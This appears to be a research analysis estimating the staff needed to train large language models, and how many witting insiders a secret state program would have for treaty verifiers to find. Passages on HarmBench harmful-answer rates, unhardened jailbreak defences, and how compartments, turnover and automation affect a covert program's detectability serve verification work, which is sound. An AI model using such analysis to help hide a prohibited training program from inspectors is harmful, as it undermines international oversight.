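Author totals are a poor guide to how hard a project was. Qwen3 lists 60 authors from Alibaba, while Intern-S1 lists 177 people from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which made its model by training Alibaba's finished one further. The laboratory did a lot of work on scientific data and images, but pretraining Qwen3 was surely the bigger job. Alibaba may reserve authorship for its main contributors.

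### Teams with similar training compute

DeepSeek-V3 is the most useful comparison because its compute is close to that of Falcon 180B and Apertus, the two largest state runs in the table. It is a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 13 percent less than Falcon 180B and half as much as Apertus.

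The raw totals are 14 people for Falcon 180B, 102 for Apertus and about 200 for DeepSeek-V3, but they cover different jobs. DeepSeek's total falls to about 150 without annotators and business staff, and the Apertus total falls to 90 without its 12 advisors. Both figures probably include the people who ran the machines, since CSCS staff are on the Apertus list and DeepSeek used its own cluster. On this basis, DeepSeek credited about 1.7 times as many people as Apertus did and used half the compute.

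The Falcon figure of 14 needs a larger correction, because Amazon ran the machines and Almazrouei and colleagues left most of the fine-tuning for later. *Apertus* lists 16 people for infrastructure and 35 for post-training, and adding both to the Falcon list would bring it to about 65. That total is only illustrative, since TII had already credited a few people with those jobs. Still, it suggests a good part of the gap between 14 and 150 comes from what the teams did and whom they counted.

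The gap between DeepSeek and the Swiss team is probably wider in labour than in the number of people named. Apertus took an estimated 14 to 20 person-years over six months, since most contributors worked on it only part-time. If DeepSeek's 150 researchers and engineers worked full time for six months, they put in 75 person-years, roughly four or five times as much. DeepSeek's true figure may be lower, because the company was also developing its R1 reasoning models, one of which it used in V3's post-training, and some of the 150 may have worked mostly on R1. It may also be higher, because V3 uses an architecture that the company had already developed for its previous model.

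Because of this difference in labour, the projects divided their money differently between staff and computing. DeepSeek's report values the whole official training run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU hour. At a hypothetical $100,000 per person-year, 75 person-years would cost $7.5 million, more than the computing. Even at $2 per GPU hour, the final Swiss run would cost $12 million, several times as much as the labour.

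Meta's author lists show that DeepSeek's team size is not typical of companies. The first LLaMA and Llama 2 each used less than a quarter of the compute of Falcon 180B. LLaMA has as many authors as Falcon, and Llama 2 has nearly five times as many. So in 2023 a state laboratory with a contractor trained a larger model than Meta did without crediting more people.

### How the models performed

In 2023 a small state team could build a model that came close to the best commercial ones. In tests by Almazrouei and colleagues, Falcon 180B did better than Llama 2 and nearly matched Google's PaLM-2 Large. They ranked it among the three best language models in the world, with PaLM-2 Large and GPT-4. The developers ran these tests themselves, on the pretrained model rather than a finished assistant.

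By 2025 the Swiss team was further behind commercial laboratories than TII had been, despite using more compute. On RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, its 70-billion-parameter Apertus assistant kept up with company models on short texts but fell behind on long ones.

| Assistant | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 94.8 | 81.9 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | 95.2 | 93.7 |
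| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1 | 93.3 |

Apertus had mixed safety results. On HarmBench, which measures how often people can get a model to give harmful answers, Apertus gave them 31.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for Llama 3.3 and 10.6 percent for Qwen2.5. The Swiss team put special effort into Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, and Apertus translated it better than Llama 3.3 did.

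DeepSeek-V3 came out nine months before Apertus and was trained with half the compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, it scored 88.5 percent on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models at the time. These results suggest that DeepSeek got more capability from each FLOP than the Swiss team did.

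Architecture probably explains part of this. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, whereas Falcon 180B and Apertus are dense models, which send every token through the whole model. Vooturi and colleagues compared the two designs on the Aurora supercomputer by training one model of each kind. Both had 1.3 billion active parameters and trained on the same 4 trillion tokens, so the compute was the same. The mixture of experts averaged 67.0 percent on nine tests, and the dense model averaged 60.3 percent. The mixture of experts reached the dense model's final score after about an eighth of the training.

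A mixture of experts is harder to train on many machines because chips have to exchange data constantly as tokens move between experts. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that does most of this communication while the chips are still calculating. Work like that helps explain why the company had so many engineers. But Vooturi and colleagues trained a small mixture of experts from a published design with only four people, so the architecture alone doesn't require a team of 150.

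### Why people per FLOP misleads

Scaling team size in proportion to compute gives absurd results for larger models. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 6,000 times as much as AuroraGPT-7B, so its team would have to be about 6,000 times as large. The estimate also varies widely depending on which list of people is used.

| Ratio taken from | People per 10²⁴ FLOP | People implied for Grok 4 |
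|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 3.7 | 1,800 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 | 7,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Mula-7B | 130 | 64,000 |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 320 | 160,000 |

People per FLOP is a poor way to compare teams because a team needs most of its staff before it trains anything and can then use far more compute without adding people. TII's 14 authors trained all three of the first Falcon models. Falcon 7B took 730 petaflop-days on 384 chips, and Falcon 180B took 43,500 petaflop-days on up to 4,096 chips. People per FLOP was therefore 60 times lower for Falcon 180B.

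Labour and compute also go to different stages. DeepSeek used about 5,000 of 2.79 million total GPU hours, or 0.2 percent, for post-training. The 31 data annotators, who probably worked mainly on post-training, make up about 16 percent of the names. A company could double its annotation staff with almost no effect on the FLOP count.

The ratio also makes a laboratory that experiments a lot look overstaffed. DeepSeek's $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs, but the people who did that work are presumably among the 150.

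### Which jobs grow with scale

xAI does not seem to have published a contributor list for Grok 4, so it is impossible to compare its team directly with the Swiss or Emirati ones. The best available approach is to ask which jobs would become harder with 100,000 chips instead of 4,096.

Keeping the machine running would become much harder. Something failed every few hours when the Swiss team trained on up to 4,096 GPUs. If failures came every three hours and each chip were equally reliable in a larger cluster, 100,000 chips would fail about every seven minutes. A run has to save its progress often enough to limit the lost work, but each save also takes time. The Swiss team chose its schedule with the Young/Daly formula, which gives the best interval as approximately:

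time between saves ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

The share of time lost to saving and repeating work is then about √(2 × time to save ÷ average time between failures). If a save takes five seconds, the loss is about 3 percent with a failure every three hours and 15 percent with one every seven minutes. Time spent restarting the job would add to both losses. A frontier laboratory would want engineers to write software that saves faster, or that replaces a broken machine without stopping the others.

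Staff numbers don't have to grow in proportion to the number of chips. With 25 times as many machines, technicians have to replace 25 times as many broken parts. But when engineers at CSCS found the Linux error that was crashing nodes, one patch fixed it across the system, and the same patch would have fixed 25,000 nodes as easily as 1,000. CSCS also automated some checks, using software to test each machine for overheating, low memory and network congestion just before a job starts.

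Small improvements in efficiency also save much more money on large training runs. Training in FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, lets chips do more arithmetic per second but can make training unstable. The Swiss team tried it late in the training of its 8-billion-parameter model. Training sped up by 26 percent, but the model's errors increased after another 300 billion tokens, and the team went back to the old format. DeepSeek tested FP8 on two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, before using it to train V3. *Nemotron-H* lists 14 people for its FP8 method alone, more than *Apertus* lists for pretraining.

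If FP8 had given the larger Apertus model the same 26 percent, it would have saved about 1.2 million GPU hours, worth about $7.5 million at $6 an hour, the lowest price that Sanders and Schneier use. The same percentage saving on a run the size of Grok 4 would be worth more than $500 million. A frontier company can therefore justify hiring a dozen specialists to work on a single number format, while a university may decide to let the run take longer. So some of the extra staff at a frontier laboratory are there to save money, and a state with plenty of chips could do without them.

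Data and reinforcement learning can occupy an almost unlimited number of people. Filtering 15 trillion tokens with software takes little more labour than filtering 5 trillion, but each new subject needs someone who can recognise good material. *Nemotron-H* lists 52 people for data, 13 of them core contributors. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are collections of tasks with a reliable way to check the answers, and a laboratory has to build more of them if it wants its model to do more kinds of work. Shanghai AI Laboratory prepared more than 1,000 kinds of task for Intern-S1.

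The work of evaluation grows with what a model can do and how many people will use it. The Swiss team tested Apertus by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages, and found nothing serious enough to delay the release. It did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, because anyone can retrain a published model to remove such protection. It left that problem to whoever offers the model to the public. The team also did not need to guard the finished model against theft. A company that sells access to a private model has to protect it against both jailbreaks and theft.

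Designing a model takes few people, whatever the model's size. *Nemotron-H* lists four people for architecture. The Swiss team used one design for both its models, with 32 layers in the smaller and 80 in the larger. A few people also choose the tokenizer and learning-rate schedule once, though they may want more experiments before an expensive run.

The Qwen reports also suggest that author lists need not grow as fast as training compute. The bibliography in *Apertus* lists about 50 authors for Alibaba's first Qwen report in 2023, 58 for Qwen2, 44 for Qwen2.5 and 60 for Qwen3 in 2025. Frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year over that period, according to Epoch AI, and Alibaba's training runs presumably grew too. The lists may omit many supporting staff, so they are better evidence of the number of main researchers than of the size of the whole team.

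### Why some state teams are small

Less compute does not explain the difference in size between state and company teams well. If it were the main reason, the two would be about the same size at equal compute, but the contributor lists for models trained with around 3 to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP range from 14 people to about 200. AuroraGPT's team named more people than Falcon's and used about a forty-fifth of the compute. Compute may matter more at the frontier, where failures are frequent and efficiency is very valuable, but no state program has yet provided evidence on that.

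Borrowed code and data explain more of the difference in team size. Apertus takes its training code from Nvidia's Megatron-LM and most of its multilingual text from FineWeb-2, a public dataset. FineWeb-2's first author, Guilherme Penedo, also prepared web data for the first Falcon. Even after removing sites that had opted out, the Swiss team had 45 trillion tokens of FineWeb-2 to choose from, three times what it trained on. Slides on Argonne's AuroraGPT (ALCF, 2025) list Dolma, an open collection of web pages, papers, code and books, among the model's data sources.

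State teams can borrow software for post-training too. For Falcon-H1R, Chaabane and colleagues used VERL, an open library for reinforcement learning, and Liger Kernels, LinkedIn's open training code. They adapted both to their model and contributed the changes back. Liger Kernels cut memory use and made each training step faster, so the ten-author team benefited from work that engineers elsewhere had already done.

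Borrowing existing code or models explains only part of the difference in team size. The first Falcon team was one of the smallest, yet it wrote its own data pipeline and its own training code, which is credited to two people. Shanghai AI Laboratory borrowed an entire pretrained model and still named 177 people. Borrowing makes a small team possible, but a laboratory may use the time it saves to attempt more.

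Pay and recruitment are harder to test, because contributor lists don't include salaries. Turnover gives some indirect evidence.

| Earlier list | People on it | Still there |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, 2023 | 14 | 3 on the next Falcon report |
| LLaMA, 2023 | 14 | 6 on the Llama 2 report |
| Qwen2.5, 2024 | 44 | At least 33 on the Qwen3 report |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | About 150 researchers and engineers | About 140 at publication |

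Alibaba and DeepSeek seem to have retained their staff much better than TII did. Meta also lost more than half of its first LLaMA authors within months, so high turnover is not unique to government teams. The DeepSeek figure covers only departures before the report came out, and some people missing from a later list had probably moved to another project.

The Swiss program has lost two of the three research engineers listed for pretraining. TII had the money to rent 4,096 chips but relied on LightOn's employees to run the pretraining, which suggests it could not easily hire such people itself. These cases show that experienced pretraining staff are scarce. But both programs finished their runs, so it isn't clear that either would have had a much larger team if it had paid more.

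A government that can pay for a large training run should also be able to afford the specialists. Twenty of them at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million for six months, while the lowest estimate for the computing behind Apertus is $36 million. A government could still fail to hire them if its rules on public pay forbid such salaries or if the specialists refuse to work for it at any salary.

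Narrower aims are most plausible as an explanation for the size of the smallest teams. TII concentrated on pretraining a mostly English model. The Intel group on Aurora wanted to show that its software worked and did no post-training. Argonne called AuroraGPT a pilot project. None of these teams had to support millions of users or keep a product ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek's report, by contrast, covers how to serve the model efficiently and includes advice to chip makers.

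Meta's first LLaMA report lists 14 authors and its Llama 2 report lists 68, although both models used no more than 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The title of the second report adds "fine-tuned chat models" to the first report's "foundation language models". Turning a pretrained model into a public assistant seems to have added far more people than the extra compute did, though Meta may also have credited contributors more generously.

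Language coverage is often the stated purpose of a national model, and it tends to make teams larger. For Romansh alone, the Swiss team had help from native speakers and linguists. A government that wanted only a capable model in one or two major languages could skip that work, along with most of what companies do for their customers. Its team might then be smaller than both the Swiss team and DeepSeek's at the same compute.

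## How many people a secret state program would need

A secret program would need about 70 people to train a model of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest public runs, and nearly 400 to train one at the current frontier. Both figures are rough estimates that add up the staff for six kinds of work, mostly using the contributor lists of open programs, and count each person once. They treat most staff as full-time because a secret program can't offer authorship to people who help for a few weeks.

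### A model the size of the largest public ones

Each value in the table has the program it comes from in brackets.

| Function | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 (Falcon, web data) | 12 (K2-V2) | 25 (Apertus) |
| Pretraining and systems | 3 (Falcon) | 12 (Apertus) | 28 (BLOOM, engineering) |
| Post-training | 6 (Falcon) | 10 (Falcon-H1R) | 35 (Apertus) |
| Evaluation | 0 (K2-V2, shared with other jobs) | 3 (Falcon) | 9 (K2-V2, as separate staff) |
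| Cluster operation | 6 (one shift post, AuroraGPT plan) | 15 (CSCS staff on Apertus) | 30 (twice the CSCS list) |
| Direction and security | 9 | 18 | 42 |
| Total | 29 | 70 | 169 |

The low total would be hard to achieve, because Amazon ran the machines for TII, and TII left most of the fine-tuning for later. The high total is also unlikely, since it combines the longest list for nearly every function.

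The central estimate for post-training is ten people. Apertus lists 35, but only eight of them were in the core team, and a secret program could skip most of the 149 languages they prepared the model for.

The last row, which covers security and direction, is the least certain because none of the open programs lists any security staff. It includes one guard post in the low case, two in the central case and five in the high case. Keeping one person at a post day and night takes about six employees. The rest of the row is people who direct the program. The low case has three, the number who lead Apertus. The central case has six, based on AuroraGPT's planning group, and the high case has 12, the number of Apertus advisors.

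The first four rows add up to 37 people in the central case, which is roughly in line with two whole teams. K2-V2 has 23 core contributors, and SK Telecom lists 38 model and data engineers. DeepSeek is an exception, because it credited about 150 researchers and engineers with a smaller run, more than the 97 in the same rows of the high column. A state that organised its work as DeepSeek did would probably need more than 169 people in total.

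### A model at the frontier

The target here is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and a hundred times the smaller target. The newest models may be several times larger. No state program is known to have trained a model of this size, so the estimate of team size relies more on companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the people named in the reports on three large commercial models.

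| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Google's Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define contributors differently. The GPT-4 count leaves out staff at Microsoft, which designed and managed the computers for OpenAI. Baker and colleagues expect all three lists to omit people such as construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees.

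These totals aren't divided by function, so the next table uses other lists to divide the work and the totals to check the result.

| Function | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 20 | 52 | 170 |
| Pretraining and systems | 28 | 50 | 163 |
| Post-training | 35 | 81 | 265 |
| Evaluation | 9 | 35 | 114 |
| Cluster operation | 30 | 87 | 375 |
| Direction and security | 36 | 78 | 138 |
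| Total | 158 | 383 | 1,225 |

For the first four functions, the low values come from SK Telecom's data group, BLOOM's engineers, the Apertus post-training list and K2-V2's evaluators. The central values for data and evaluation are Nvidia's 52 data contributors to Nemotron-H and the roughly 35 people who evaluated and studied BLOOM. DeepSeek does not divide its 150 researchers and engineers by stage, so the central values for pretraining and post-training are each a third of that total, with the company's 31 annotators added to post-training. The high values are Gemini's 712 core contributors, divided in the same proportions as the central values.

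The first four rows add up to 92 people in the low case and 218 in the central case, close to the sizes of the core groups for GPT-4 and Llama 3. The match is partly luck, because much of the division is guesswork, but it suggests that the central values are at least plausible for the commercial models of a few years ago.

The number of people running the cluster grows the most in the high case. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, about 25 times as many as the Swiss team used for Apertus. If three of the 15 CSCS staff on Apertus spent their time replacing broken parts, a cluster 25 times as large would need 75 people for repairs. The other 12, who mostly fix software, might be enough for the larger cluster too, for a total of 87. If all 15 jobs grew with the number of chips, the total would be 375.

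The estimate for direction and security assumes five guard posts in the low case, ten in the middle case and 20 in the high case. The low case also includes six planners, the same number as AuroraGPT. The middle and high cases each include 18 people instead, the number DeepSeek lists for business and compliance.

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the central estimate by five or six. This is the first of four adjustments a verifier has to make, and it helps the verifier because a larger run requires more people as well as more chips. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier, training the smaller model in a hundred days would take about 1,450 chips, and training Grok 4 in the same time would take about 145,000.

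*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce an AI agreement, reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million untraced. According to the study, a site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to conceal, though inspectors could not rule it out. The smaller model would need a far smaller site, so inspectors looking for a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP may depend more on human sources, even though there would be fewer of them.

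The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power a determined state could divert before an agreement began. A reader commenting on *Plan A*, a post about the group's proposed agreement, quotes a range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a median equal to 1.5 million H100s. The median implies a future world total of more than 100 million H100s and does not allow for later detection. A hidden stock of that size could complete about ten training runs as large as Grok 4's in a hundred days. The group calls its analysis very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a state might find it harder to assemble the people for a frontier run than the chips.

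A state that split its computers among many small sites would need more people. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that advocates halting the development of superhuman AI, simulated training spread over the internet. In the paper, such a network needs tens of thousands of small groups of chips, and technicians visit each group to set it up and maintain it. If one technician could look after 100 groups, a network of 20,000 would need 200 technicians, more than twice the central estimate for the whole cluster at a single site.

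### Who would know what the program was for

Only some of these workers would be witting. There is no good evidence on the share, so the next table relies on a judgment for each function. It counts everyone involved in directing the program as witting, and everyone who designs, trains or tests the model except annotators. It also counts a quarter of the data staff, a fifth of the cluster staff and a sixth of the security staff. Officials outside the program who approve the money and the site also know its purpose, and the table allows for ten of them for the smaller program and 30 for the larger.

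| Function | Workers, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Witting | Workers, frontier | Witting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12 | 3 | 52 | 13 |
| Pretraining and systems | 12 | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| Post-training | 10 | 10 | 81 | 50 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| Cluster operation | 15 | 3 | 87 | 17 |
| Direction and security | 18 | 8 | 78 | 28 |
| Outside officials | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 49 | 383 | 223 |

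The witting totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If only the pretraining staff and the directors knew, there would be 18 witting participants in the smaller program and 68 in the larger. If every worker and official knew, the totals would be 80 and 413.

The relevant total depends on whether inspectors are relying on whistleblowers or interviews. A whistleblower has to understand that something is wrong, so the number of witting participants better indicates how many potential whistleblowers there are. Interviews can also work with people who don't understand what they have seen. Baker and colleagues point out that interviewees may reveal a violation unintentionally, for example through inconsistent answers. A technician who describes thousands of chips running for three months gives an inspector useful evidence, even if he believes the chips were used for weather forecasting.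 For interviews, the relevant totals are closer to 70 and 383.

These figures leave out former staff. If a fifth of the witting participants left and were replaced each year, 78 people would have known about a program that started with 49 by the end of its third year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden effort using the 1.5 percent of chips it could not trace would need more than a decade to produce rapid self-improvement in AI. After ten years at the same turnover, 147 people would have known about the smaller program and 669 about the larger one. TII's turnover after the first Falcon was much faster, though a secret program would presumably try harder to keep its staff.

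### Building a team or directing a company

A state could have a public laboratory build its own team or direct an existing commercial laboratory to do the work. The number of workers might be similar, but different outsiders would already know who the workers were in each case.

A public laboratory would have to recruit from a small group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty with commentary, puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with a critical group likely in the hundreds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of experts who could contribute to frontier models or to making advanced chips at "hundreds to thousands". In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate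 under a wider definition. The central frontier program needs about 100 people for pretraining and post-training, not counting annotators. That is 2 percent of the 5,000 but could be a large part of the critical group.

Recruitment would also expose the program to people who never joined it. If one in three candidates accepted, a program that hired 100 specialists would have made offers to 300, and the 200 who declined would know that someone had tried to recruit them. They might not learn the program's real purpose, but several similar offers from an obscure institute would be worth an inspector's attention, particularly if the people who accepted then stopped publishing.

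An agreement would also change the labour market. Scher expects a credible ban would cut total effort on frontier research to about 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If today's effort is 5,000 people, the equivalent of 50 to 500 would remain. Fifty would be enough to staff the small program but not the frontier one. The decline might be smaller in a state running its own program, because it could promise its researchers protection from prosecution at home. Researchers who lost their jobs to the ban might also be easier to hire.

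Former employers, coauthors and students usually know what a public laboratory's staff work on. Much of that information is already public. The Falcon reports name 48 people, and three reports from Shanghai AI Laboratory name about 310. Once an agreement began, verifiers could use such lists to choose people to interview. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes tracking relevant experts to confirm that they are not working on covert projects. The lists would be less useful for tracking new graduates, and they are a poor guide to contractors. For example, an inspector could not have found TII's contractor LightOn from TII's later papers.

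A state that used a commercial laboratory would get people who already work together. It would avoid most of the recruitment and perhaps a year or more of building tools, but hundreds of colleagues outside the program would know the staff. If a company with 1,000 technical employees assigned 218 of them to a secret run, the other 782 could notice that those colleagues had stopped working on the company's products. Investors, former employees and rival recruiters would also know many of the people assigned.

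The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a small number of companies have the necessary computing power, so there are few to watch. Scher classes developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic as "high-risk organizations", which would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. He proposes resident auditors, automated code reviews, and regular statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions that no banned research is under way. A public laboratory that had never trained a large model might not be on the list of high-risk organizations.

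Some supporters of a national AI project doubt that a company could keep it secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that commercial laboratories cannot adopt the security the technology requires, for cultural and economic reasons. It recommends a new data centre with security designed in from the start. This plan would combine features of both routes, because the specialists would probably still come from companies.

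Past American practice also suggests a mixture. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reviewed 35 past US innovations and classed each as government-led or purely private. The government led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the earlier AI developments, and it mostly led through consortia and private contracts. The first Falcon had the same arrangement. Inspectors who covered public laboratories and leading AI companies could therefore still miss a smaller contractor, though its managers would add to the number of people who knew about the program.

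In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The proposal did not involve breaking an agreement, because none existed. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American national project could use the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips and carry out a training run of around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 600 times the estimate for Grok 4. A project of that size is far outside the range of the staffing evidence and would be very difficult to hide.

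### How open components lower the estimate

Published data, code and models reduce the number of people a state needs, especially for the smaller run. The central estimate for that run is 70 people, including 12 for pretraining and 12 for data. It would fall to 55 if the state could manage with four people for pretraining, like the Intel team that borrowed its data and design, and five for data. It would not fall much further, because open components do not replace technicians, guards or officials.

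A program that started from a finished model, as the Falcon-H1R team did, would need even fewer specialists. Open components help less in building a frontier model because companies keep their best models and many of their efficiency methods private.

A ban on frontier research would not remove methods that are already public, and some new ones would be hard to stop. Scher cites a study that found researchers had used less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. But he cites evidence that several of the most important innovations behave differently at large scale, so a team would have to test them on larger machines before relying on them. The estimate for a single run does not include the staff and computing time for those tests.

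If capability per FLOP keeps rising as it did between Falcon 180B and DeepSeek-V3, a team of 70 will be able to train better models each year without growing, and more dangerous work will fall below a limit based on today's frontier compute.

### What secrecy adds

Secrecy increases the number of workers a program needs, even when it reduces the number who know the program's purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that a national AI project would need more protection than most of the secure rooms where American officials handle classified material. It would need its own servers with no outside connection. It would also need people to investigate its equipment suppliers, test its systems for hidden ways in, and vet every worker. The FBI checked the backgrounds of the Manhattan Project's employees, who numbered nearly 129,000 at their peak, including construction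 workers.

A new data centre would add builders and suppliers, whom the estimates leave out. Many would finish before training began, but they would know where the building was and roughly how much power and cooling it had. Baker and colleagues note that putting a data centre underground, or disguising it as another kind of facility, would probably require more accomplices than building it normally. Interfering with monitored chips would probably require more accomplices too. They could include people who find weaknesses in the hardware, tamper with it, or change its design at the factory, and who might have no other connection to AI.

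Dividing the work into closed compartments could require more people, judging by the staffing of open programs. If each of the 48 entries in the K2-V2 report had been a separate person who did only that job, the core group would have been about twice as large. Counted the same way, the first Falcon team would have grown from 14 people to 52. Those are upper limits, since one person could have filled several part-time roles within the same compartment. But small teams work well largely because the same people understand the data, the code and the training run. A program that stopped its staff from talking to each other would need more people, more time or both.

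The central estimates include 12 security workers for the smaller program and 60 for the larger, but no extra technical staff to allow for compartments. If compartments increased the staff in the first four functions by half, the totals would be about 89 and 492. Verifiers shouldn't assume that all the additional people would know what the model was for.

### How far AI systems can replace staff

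AI systems that write code and run experiments push the estimate down, and they reduce the number of witting participants most, because they replace people who design and train the model. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. In another case from 2026, a single engineer supervised an AI port of Bun, a large program for running JavaScript software. (A port is a rewrite of existing software for another language or system.)

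Porting a program is well suited to AI because the original shows what the new version should do, so errors are fairly easy to find. A pretraining team has no finished model to copy and has to decide which data to use, which experiments are worth the computing time, and whether a strange result comes from the method or a broken chip.

The share of code that AI writes is also much larger than the share of labour it saves. If engineers spend 40 percent of their time writing code and AI takes over 80 percent of that work, it saves 32 percent of their time, or less if they have to spend longer checking the code. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress, which suggests something other than writing code still limits the work.

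Research may be harder to automate than engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the conference papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and newer models may do better. Automated engineering might also be enough for a secret program that aimed to scale up known methods rather than discover new ones.

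The next table shows how the central estimates would change if AI did either 32 percent or all of the work in data, pretraining, post-training and evaluation.

| Share of technical work done by AI | Workers, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Witting | Workers, frontier | Witting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 49 | 383 | 223 |
| 32 percent | 58 | 40 | 313 | 176 |
| All | 33 | 21 | 165 | 75 |

The open programs in the estimates already used some AI assistance, so part of the reduction in the second row may be double counted. No laboratory is known to have reached the level of automation in the third row, and even that row includes technicians, directors, security staff and officials. Baker and colleagues similarly expect that people may continue to lead organisations, maintain data centres and oversee AI systems after engineering is automated. But an inspector would find it much harder to reach 21 witting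 participants, most of them officials, managers or security officers, than a group that included two dozen researchers with friends at other laboratories.

A commercial laboratory may have the most capable AI systems for engineering work in-house, while a public laboratory would have to use a published model or buy access from a company. Purchased access would leave records outside the government's control. Scher proposes that inspectors check what people ask AI systems to do on declared chips, and he notes that close monitoring of AI raises fewer legal objections than close monitoring of researchers. He also warns that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, especially those small enough to run on consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training all AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone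 could remove that training, but that person would also be knowingly taking part in the program.

### Whether open programs are a fair guide

The main objection to these estimates is that open programs are a poor guide to secret ones. A government that cared only about capability could skip the work open programs do for students, minor languages and customers, and pick a few exceptional engineers. Averages from public lists would not show how small such a team could be. The estimates could also be too low, because public lists omit many support staff and officials.

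Secrecy would remove only some of the work, because a secret training run needs the same data, breaks down as often and requires the same repairs as an open one. The estimates also try to exclude tasks that exist only because a program is public. For example, they base the smaller-scale post-training team on Falcon-H1R's ten authors, not on everyone who helped Apertus with its languages. Companies are useful evidence because they pay their engineers a great deal and have good reason not to hire more than they need. OpenAI still named 85 core contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff.

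These replies work better for the frontier program than for the smaller one, because very small teams pretrained Falcon 180B and Intel's models on Aurora. Inspectors who expect whistleblowers to expose a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP should test their plans against the low estimate of 29 workers, or a witting group of about 20, as well as the central estimate. At the frontier, the low estimate of 158 workers is less certain because it combines lists from programs that trained much smaller models.

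The objection is hardest to answer for a state that already employs specialists in secret. Its intelligence agencies and military laboratories may have engineers who have never appeared on a public author list and whose colleagues have held security clearances for years. Such a state would need fewer outside recruits, and inspectors would get little help from the published names they can use to watch TII or Shanghai AI Laboratory. Public records don't show how many such engineers exist or whether any of them has run a large pretraining job.

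## Whether someone inside a secret state program would report it

A secret program would have 49 witting participants at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 223 at the frontier, according to the previous section's central estimates. The chance that any of them would tell a verifier also depends on how likely each is to talk, which nobody has measured for a team like this.

### How team size affects the chance of disclosure

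Suppose that each of N people has the same probability p of disclosing the program in any year, and that nobody's choice affects anyone else's. One person stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. All N people stay quiet for t years with probability (1 − p)ᴺᵗ, so the chance of at least one disclosure is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ

The table gives the result over three years, in percent.

| People who know | p = 0.01 percent a year | p = 0.1 percent a year |
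|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 13.9 |
| 500 | 13.9 | 77.7 |
| 5,000 | 77.7 | More than 99.9 |

When p is small, the risk that someone talks depends only on the product of N, p and t, so making each person ten times as likely to talk has the same effect as telling ten times as many people. Fifty people with a p of 0.1 percent are as risky for the state as 500 people with a p of 0.01 percent. Verifiers can't make a state hire more staff, but they may be able to raise p.

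The chance of disclosure within three years would be even if p were about 0.1 percent a year in the frontier program and nearly 0.5 percent a year in the smaller one.

### Grimes's estimates from exposed conspiracies

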